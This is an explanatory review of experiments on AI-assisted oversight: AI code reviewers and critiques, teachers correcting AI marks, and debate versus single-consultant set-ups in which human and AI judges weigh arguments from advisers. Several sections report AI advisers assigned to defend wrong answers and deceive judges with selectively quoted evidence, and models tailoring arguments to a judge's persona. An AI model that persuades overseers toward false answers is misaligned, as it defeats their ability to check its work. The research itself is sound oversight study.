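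Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average, though the averages elsewhere in the paper (7.1 issues kept out of 8.8) come to about 81%. Developers kept nearly all of the issues on the perfect list, so they may have been somewhat selective with GPT-4's. But the outside developers rated how severe GPT-4's issues were, not whether they were real, so it's unclear how many of the issues kept were wrong. Even the perfect list saved no time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

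Software researchers still rely on the experiment, although it used a GPT-4 model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, cites it as evidence against trusting such reviews too much. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted one. Developers may dislike this order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred a tool that presented the AI's review at the start to one they could consult on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study also named false positives as a concern.

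A critique may also pull different reviewers towards the same verdict. In the feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the four anchored on the critique, but with so few people and only one paper, it could easily be chance. The rating the paper deserved is also unknown.

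Recent tests that do include correct work tend to use AI reviewers. Sabry (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier experiment in which AI reviewers rejected far more correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Sabry found a smaller effect. On the most carefully checked labels, the AI reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. In a batch of 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, requiring explanations and fixes would add about two false alarms but would also give the developer about nine fixes that pass the tests.

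The original experiment reported a wrongful rejection rate of 60.7%. Sabry found that its verification code had never run the tests in one benchmark, so programs labeled "correct" there did not necessarily work. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have been accurate criticism. Measuring false alarms requires texts that are known to be sound, which is probably one reason so many studies only plant errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that this approach doesn't measure false alarms.

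### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

An unfairly low mark, like a wrong critique, makes good work look worse than it is. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The teachers saw which of the five answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark. Some reviewed an exercise with four right answers, where the fair mark was 8, and others reviewed one with a single right answer, where the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly labelled the proposed mark as coming from a colleague or an AI.

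The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the estimate was imprecise.

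Teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to an equally harsh colleague, but this doesn't mean they corrected harsh errors less than lenient ones. Whether the proposed mark was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's, their own marks ended up further from the fair mark when it was too lenient than when it was too harsh.

The reason is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the AI's harshness made it seem competent, and in their statistical analysis its perceived ability accounts for much of the effect. Yet teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings could partly be justifications for those marks. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were more confident with technology, but some of these group differences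 could be due to chance.

Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how much worse they did than they would have without one. The teachers also saw no argument for the mark, which a critic would have supplied. Real work also rarely comes with a list of which parts are correct.

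## Hidden-text experiments: one adviser compared with two opponents

A separate series of experiments tests whether hearing an opposing argument makes judges less likely to be misled, which studies of critique assistance can't show. In these experiments, judges answer hard questions with the help of either one adviser or two opponents.

In the usual design, the advisers have read a short story and the judge has not. This is meant to imitate a situation in which an expert knows far more than the person checking the work. The judge sees a question about the story, two possible answers, the advisers' arguments and the passages they quote. Software marks the quotations that come from the story, so an adviser can't pass off an invented one as genuine. The stories are mostly old science fiction of about 5,000 words, which few judges will know.

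The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most of the experiments use questions that people tended to get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but got right with unlimited time. Each right answer is paired with a wrong answer that readers found tempting.

An adviser who defends the wrong answer is like a critic with a wrong critique, since both argue plausibly against something true. But in these experiments the judge always chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, so a mistake is a wrong choice and not strictly a false alarm.

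### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), still let its 194 judges look at the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts. Judges had only the story on some questions, the story and the excerpts for both answers on others, and the story, excerpts and arguments on the rest.

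Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. Judges who said in a follow-up survey that they had read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't, but those who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

The two writers had argued independently, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies that point out the other side's flaws. They added such replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). One question asked about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was to deliver its passengers to its masters unharmed, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters.

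The writer defending the wrong answer called the correct argument deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent, and supported this with a genuine quotation about rabbits in a snare. The writer defending the right answer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted a line in which the masters only want to question and examine the passengers. A judge who saw only the first reply could easily have chosen the wrong answer.

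Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each verdict and could abstain. The table shows their verdicts under the original scoring, which rewarded an answer if the judge was at least 60% sure.

| What the judge had | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, excerpts, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

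The difference is not statistically significant. Judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time before they read the replies, so the replies barely changed their accuracy. When Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong verdicts fell to about 13% with or without arguments. Abstaining reduced wrong verdicts more than the replies did, but it left about a fifth of the questions unanswered.

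### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues suspected that those judges had learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. They hid the story completely, let the judge question the advisers, and let each session run until the judge chose to stop. Most of the advisers came from New York University's debate team. A lone consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so that the judge could see the same amount of material in both set-ups.

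Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that just reaches conventional statistical significance. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge with full access to the story would have been right only about 92.5% of the time.

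Consultancy looks worse when measured by judges' scores than by their accuracy. A judge who gives each answer 50% at the start and stops immediately scores −1 under the logarithmic rule. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for about 0.2 of the consultancy figure, and without it the score would be roughly −1. Although judges in consultancies picked the right answer three times out of four, their confident mistakes lost them about as many points as their correct verdicts gained.

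The experiment also included GPT-4, which was poor at deception. The table shows how often human judges were right with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Debate | Consultancy overall | Consultant defends right answer | Consultant defends wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% is an inference from the two figures beside it, and assumes that consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often.)

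Skilled people arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, and GPT-4 only 13% of the time. Judges did better when GPT-4 was lying than when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie settled the question for judges, whereas its honest arguments left them in some doubt. GPT-4 also kept repeating quotations. Because it was such an unconvincing adviser, an opponent had little to correct, and judges did no better with debate than with consultancy.

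In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident in an answer were right 88% of the time. Judges were overconfident in all four set-ups when their confidence was above 90%. At lower confidence, they were too cautious in human debates but still overconfident in human consultancies.

Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy set-up only in June, and the participants changed over those months, which makes the comparison less certain. There were 96 human consultancies and 154 human debates, so the ten-point gap could be considerably smaller or larger with another sample.

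### More persuasive advisers

Researchers soon overcame GPT-4's weakness as a liar. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The main test used 21 human judges and 47 questions, with three rounds and at most 900 words of argument in total.

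| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The human result is impressive because people who could read the stories scored 89% on a similar but less strictly filtered set of questions. AI judges without the story still scored far below the 92.5% they reached when they could read it.

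Human judges struggled most when the consultant was wrong. Khan and colleagues plot the results for correct and wrong consultants separately without giving the numbers, but they describe judges' performance with a correct consultant as quite similar to debate. If that means about 88% accuracy, the overall consultancy accuracy of 78% implies about 68% with a wrong consultant. On this rough estimate, AI consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled people about a third of the time, close to the rate for skilled human consultants.

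Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. The judges in debates were somewhat underconfident, unlike the judges in Michael and colleagues' study. This difference may partly come from the answer scale, which didn't let judges report more than 95% confidence. Counting only verdicts with at least 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advisers were by changing the model and the number of candidate arguments. With AI judges, greater persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate when the judge heard from a single consultant.

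In consultancy, more persuasive arguments can make the judge less accurate. Suppose honest consultants convince the judge 80% of the time and dishonest ones 30% of the time. The judge is then right in 80% of the honest cases and 70% of the dishonest ones, or 75% overall. If better arguments raise the success rates to 90% and 50%, accuracy falls to 70%, because dishonest consultants gain 20 points and honest ones only 10. Khan and colleagues found this pattern and think it arose because developers had trained the models to be honest. The models already argued well for right answers, so selecting the best of many arguments mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones. In debate, the honest side gained more from this selection.

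Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, but Khan and colleagues ran a smaller test with human judges. They had two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, each debate a copy of itself. Human judges were less accurate in both cases than when GPT-4-Turbo did the same. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants. The two performed about equally well with human judges, even though AI judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other, so a model's persuasiveness to AI judges only imperfectly predicts its persuasiveness to people.

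The results of Michael and colleagues fit the same pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. The benefit in debate may be smaller in other settings. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks and found that stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly.

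### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Human judges in the main test gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. The table shows the most common causes.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
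| Judge couldn't get the key evidence out of the wrong consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted the wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Adviser on the right side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Debater on the right side didn't answer the opponent adequately | – | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly show that the right answer was right | 5% | 26% |

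Consultancy errors often occurred because the consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and left out the ones that refuted it. Few occurred because the judge simply believed whatever the consultant said. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when a consultant produced none, they couldn't be sure whether there was none or the consultant was hiding it. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their consultancy errors, and their judges described consultancies as considerably harder to judge than debates.

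An opponent can supply the missing passage, so the debater defending the right answer has to find and quote it. In two thirds of the debate errors, that debater chose poor quotations. The story often contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater overlooked it or repeated quotations from an earlier round. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 46% of the debate errors involved an honest debater who failed to present important evidence, even though most of the debaters were experienced. A writer whose report is criticised would face the same difficulty in choosing a figure for a short reply.

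In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could refute the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues recommend requiring one more round in both situations, which seems an easy remedy. These percentages don't prove that stopping early caused the errors, though, since judges may have stopped just as early in many debates that they judged correctly.

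Many errors seem to have been lapses by individual judges. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on the same question, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, as the jury calculations predict when errors are fairly independent. It isn't clear whether combining verdicts corrected for careless judges or evened out differences between good and bad debates. With an AI judge, taking a majority of several verdicts raised accuracy by four percentage points in debate but lowered it slightly in consultancy, presumably because the same one-sided argument misled the judge repeatedly.

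### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy may lose to debate only because the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Few people would consult an expert that unreliable. Kenton and colleagues, who used the same baseline, acknowledge that it is probably weak.

Accuracy in consultancy is an average of two numbers. If the consultant is right on a fraction *q* of the questions, the judge's accuracy is

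*q* × (accuracy with a right consultant) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy with a wrong consultant).

With the human consultants of Michael and colleagues, the judge's expected accuracy is 0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of questions on which the consultant is right. This gives 74% when *q* is one half and 85% when *q* is 90%, slightly more than the 84% for debate. Consultancy matches debate when the consultant is right on about 86% of questions. With the rougher figures from Khan and colleagues, a consultant who is right 90% of the time would bring the judge to 86%, just below the 88% for debate.

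But a judge who trusted this consultant without considering its arguments would be right 90% of the time. The next table applies the figures from Michael and colleagues to 100 answers from such a consultant, assuming that debate works equally well whichever side is right.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the adviser | 10 | 0 | 90 |
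| Consultancy | 4 | 11 | 85 |
| Debate | 2 | 14 | 84 |

With both methods, the judge catches most of the adviser's errors but also rejects more right answers than the total number of wrong ones. As with the critic who always objects, whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

The recalculation is only a guide. Judges who knew the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right but less so when it was wrong. A good consultant's few errors would also tend to fall on the hardest questions, where the judge is least able to notice them.

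*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes a baseline in which the adviser chooses its own side. Developers would train it to be as convincing as possible, then adopt whichever answer it chose to defend. If right answers are easier to argue for, an adviser trained only to convince will choose them. Roger thinks this could even beat debate when judges are erratic. In one example, the judge understands only Spanish and most of the quotations are in English. In a debate, the judge is usually guessing, but an adviser that has no information about the language problem does best by always choosing the right answer, in case the judge understands.

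The proposal fails where the wrong answer is more convincing, because a deceptive adviser would then always choose it. Random assignment would put the adviser on the right side half the time. Khan, the 2024 experiment's lead author, objected in a reply to the post that non-experts have great trouble telling truth from lies when they hear only one side. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either alone, but would have to choose when comparing them.

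In another reply, someone who had worked on the consultancy experiments defends the coin flip. They say the aim was to measure how much useful information each method gives the judge, and nobody intended to use such a consultant in practice. If the adviser starts out 90% reliable, the judge can do well by deferring, which makes differences between methods hard to see. They add that open consultancy should be compared with an open version of debate, in which the adviser also chooses its side but faces an opponent.

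Kenton and colleagues compared one adviser with two opponents, using AI judges. On tasks with a hidden text, the adviser chose the right answer for 88% of the questions, and judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. But they found the adviser about equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. Judges rejected wrong choices much more often in debate, though they also rejected right ones somewhat more often. The advisers had not been trained to persuade a judge, so the experiment doesn't test Roger's prediction that such training would push them towards the truth.

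In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for both kinds of consultancy. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the adviser picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well there without providing any oversight.

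They propose measuring how much an adviser gains by telling the truth. If the judge believes an honest adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the measure is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. It doesn't depend on how often the adviser lies, so the coin flip doesn't affect it.

Debate scores higher than consultancy when the measure is applied roughly to the human advisers of Michael and colleagues, using the share of verdicts won in place of the judge's probability. An honest adviser does about equally well in both, winning about 88% of the time in consultancy and 84% in debate, but a liar wins 40% of the time in consultancy and only 16% in debate. The measure comes to about 0.79 for consultancy and 1.66 for debate. In a small test of their own, with 100 mathematics questions and an AI judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that debate did best, while consultancy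 gave honesty less of an advantage than asking the judge for an unaided verdict.

The objection is therefore right about accuracy, since debate may not help a judge who has a reliable adviser, and may even make the judge less accurate. But the coin flip can't explain why wrong advisers persuade judges much less often when an opponent is present.

### Whether the reply or the passage does the work

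An opponent in these experiments can dispute an argument and reveal parts of the story that the judge would otherwise never see. A reviewer who already has the text needs only the arguments disputed, so it matters how much of the benefit comes from each.

Several results suggest that quoted passages helped judges more than arguments did. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts helped human judges but arguments did not. Thirteen of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also tested an AI judge, which was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Being able to argue freely helped the side with the wrong answer explain away the evidence.

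Extra rounds of debate did little to improve AI judges' accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither could rebut the other in the first round, yet AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. They suspect that debate succeeds on these stories more because quotations are checked than because debaters expose flaws in each other's arguments.

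*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of replies more directly, again with an AI judge. In its *double consultancy*, the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer, with no rebuttals. With only one round, this looks the same to the judge as a debate. Before training, verdicts were equally accurate in both formats, but models trained to win debates led to more accurate verdicts than models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent may therefore make an adviser's arguments more useful even when nobody replies.

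Judges who heard only a consultant lacked the passages that a dishonest consultant had reason to leave out, and an opponent has every reason to find those. The amount of quoted text can't explain why debate helped. The human consultants of Michael and colleagues quoted more new material per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), and judges still did worse with them. None of these experiments hid the story and gave people two one-sided cases without replies, so how much the rebuttal itself adds for human judges remains unknown.

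A judge who can read the text may not need an opponent to reveal it. The AI judges in Kenton and colleagues' study were most accurate when they had the article, and less accurate with debate. Debate also has a more mixed record when no text is hidden. The ten-point advantage over consultancy is therefore a poor guide to how much debate would help a reviewer who has a short report and time to read it. It may be a better guide when a critic cites sources the reviewer hasn't read, provided that someone can check the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a debater on the wrong side could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true.

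## Experiments with judges who already hold a view

Judges of the hidden stories had no reason to favour either answer, but most reviewers form some opinion before they read a critique. If the reviewer of the drug trial already suspects that companies exaggerate their results, she needs little persuading that the survival curves cross. She may dismiss the same critique, even when it is right, if she admires the research team.

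### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and recruited 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge read a factual claim, said whether it was true, and rated their confidence. The judge then either heard two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides or questioned a single consultant assigned a side at random. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the advisers could cite sources.

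One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A person who trusts masks could easily get that wrong. The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, so a judge's general outlook poorly predicted whether their first answer was right.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
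| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's final lead was 15 points for mainstream judges and only 5 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this difference, but their direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on the group was not significant (p = 0.13). Debate's lead among sceptics could also be due to chance. There were 448 sessions of each kind, but they came from only 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than that many independent sessions would provide.

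The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19 and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

The consultancy results also show what happens when an adviser agrees or disagrees with the judge.

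| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

As expected, most judges (81%) stayed wrong when a wrong consultant agreed with them. When a right consultant disagreed with the judge, the judge dismissed the consultant in a quarter of sessions. But when judges started with the right answer, wrong consultants talked them out of it about half the time. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, yet by their own figures, judges ended up on the consultant's side in about 60% of the sessions where the two initially disagreed.

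Across all sessions with a wrong consultant, 39% of judges were wrong at the start and 63% at the end. With a right consultant, 84% ended up right. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. The break-even point was 86% for the skilled human consultants in the hidden-text experiments.

Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%. Judges were overconfident in both formats, mostly when their confidence was above 80%.

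### Ten unfamiliar technologies

People had argued about COVID-19 for years before that experiment. Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which judges would have weaker views, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. They collected verdicts from 507 people in five experiments, published in October 2026. Before reading a debate or questioning a consultant, each person chose between two general statements about a technology and then between two specific ones. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants, in three turns of at most 100 words.

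In one pair of specific statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then gave up. The debater defending the false statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who believes that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would find this hard to fault.

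The main comparison is between the first two rows of the table. The other two groups also read debates and gave a verdict before discussing it.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later discussed with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

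Debate probably helps less than the headline result suggests. The debate group gained 16 points, but it started ten points below the consultancy group and below random guessing, so it had more wrong answers to correct. Many of these judges were also unsure, with an average confidence of 58 out of 100, and some of the gain may come from people who guessed twice.

Final accuracy differs by only nine points. With groups this small, the true difference could be between 6 points in favour of consultancy and 24 in favour of debate, by a rough calculation. The gains differ by 19 points, with a range of about 2 to 36. The consultancy group also contained a larger share of people whose general belief was true (48 of 80, against 47 of 92), which should have made its task easier.

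Pooling the three debate groups gives a more reliable estimate. Of 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. 58 people moved from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So debate probably helps on these questions, but by about ten percentage points rather than sixteen. It is less clear whether debate beats consultancy, because only 80 people had a consultant.

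In every debate group, judges who held a false general belief were still wrong more than half the time after the debate. In the main group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different claim on the same technology after the debate, to see whether a correction would carry over. These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the earlier claim, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

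### Where the advantage of an opponent comes from

Debate could beat consultancy by correcting more of the judges' wrong answers or by turning fewer of their right answers into wrong ones. Readers can separate these two effects using the published figures.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *Wrong at first, right at the end* | | |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 43% | 42% |
| Technologies, all judges | 35% | 41% |
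| *Right at first, wrong at the end* | | |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 13% | 36% |
| Technologies, all judges | 11% | 44% |

In both experiments, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong. Its whole advantage came from judges who started out right and kept their answer. With all three debate groups pooled, 16% of the judges who began right on the technology questions changed to the wrong answer, still far below 44%. An exception was sceptical judges of the COVID-19 claims, who changed their answers in much the same way in both formats.

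One fairly simple explanation is that a judge who was right for weak reasons may not be able to think of a reply to a fluent case for the other side, and an opponent supplies one. A judge who was wrong needs someone to argue for the right answer, and a consultant does that half the time, with nobody to dispute it.

If the same holds for critiques, a rebuttal should help most when the text is sound and the reviewer initially thought so. It may help much less when the reviewer distrusted the text from the start. Neither experiment tested this directly, because the judges chose between two claims and did not review a text.

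### Voting and discussion

A panel might dilute one judge's mistaken belief, and in theory, juries help when their members' errors are independent. Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting people who had read the same debate on their own into 72 groups of three and counting the majority's answer. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

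These are the largest gains in the study, but voting accounts for only a small part of them. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the groups were right 58.6% of the time after the debate, so taking a majority added about four points. This almost exactly matches the jury calculation, which predicts a rise to 63%. Before the debate, individuals were right slightly less than half the time, so voting lowered the groups' starting score and made their gain look larger. Weighting votes by confidence changed the final score by only two groups out of 72.

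After the debate, groups in which most members held the false general belief were right 41.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for other groups. A panel therefore offers little protection against a misconception most of its members share.

In another experiment, two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question with a neutral coordinator in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. After discussion with two AI models, each told to defend one of the answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

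Discussion sometimes helps. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites studies in which structured deliberation made teams of human experts better forecasters, and Carro and colleagues cite one in which even a minute of discussion helped small groups. Experts bring different knowledge to a discussion. The people in the chat rooms were not experts and had all just read the same debate, so they may have had little to tell each other.

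### AI judges with beliefs

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Claude Sonnet 4, with no belief imposed on it, was right 85% of the time before a debate and 79% after, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate helped AI judges only above some threshold of ability.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude judges with a false belief became less accurate after debate (13% to 8%) and more accurate after consultancy (11% to 21%). Those with a true belief became more accurate after debate and less accurate after consultancy (92% to 75%). It seems these judges tended to defer to a lone consultant but used a debate to confirm what they already thought. The researchers also told them to change their minds only for strong reasons,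 so some of this behavior may be obedience.

When several copies of Claude discussed a debate, the majority usually prevailed, whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer gave it up in 17.7%. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers in 16.5% of cases and wrong answers in 8.6%, even though the correct minorities had been slightly more confident than the wrong ones. Requiring the panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

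In panels that mixed different models, wrong minorities gave way more often than correct ones, the reverse of the pattern in uniform panels. This difference was statistically clear only with seven judges. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it isn't known which kind of variety helped.

A critic that knows a judge's opinion could tailor its arguments to that opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models allowed to choose a position tended to defend the one that suited the judge's persona over the one they had favoured beforehand. This may matter less in debates, because both sides can tailor their arguments. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the personas of their human participants, and the judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

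### Believing that the AI is usually right

A judge with no opinion on a question may still have an opinion about the adviser. Recchia and colleagues told all their judges that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which was true, as it answered 75% of the questions correctly. Because every judge was told this, the experiments can't show how much the statement changed anyone's accuracy. They show how well people who have been told this can find the AI's errors.

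In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Judges who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. Neither group did better than the AI alone, and the four-point difference could be due to chance.

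The arguments did help when the AI's own answer was wrong, which is the case that matters most for false alarms, but this analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated. Each of the 192 judges saw one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 still answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, the judge noticed that the AI had contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. Judges would probably find fewer contradictions with a more consistent AI.

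The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also had a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

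After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than when they first read them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened in both waves of the experiment, including the one that paid $15 for every right answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But many participants treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One found "no information which specifically disputed" the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. Another leaned towards the AI's answer on a legal question because "more often than not, AI is correct".

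Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A wrong answer to a hard legal question may have plenty of support online, and an unbiased researcher who found that support would become more confident too. Experts also thought that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of the things it suggested checking would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

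Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly all of them. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the results are still a reason to have some reviewers check a text before they see the critique.

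### The judge's own confidence as a filter

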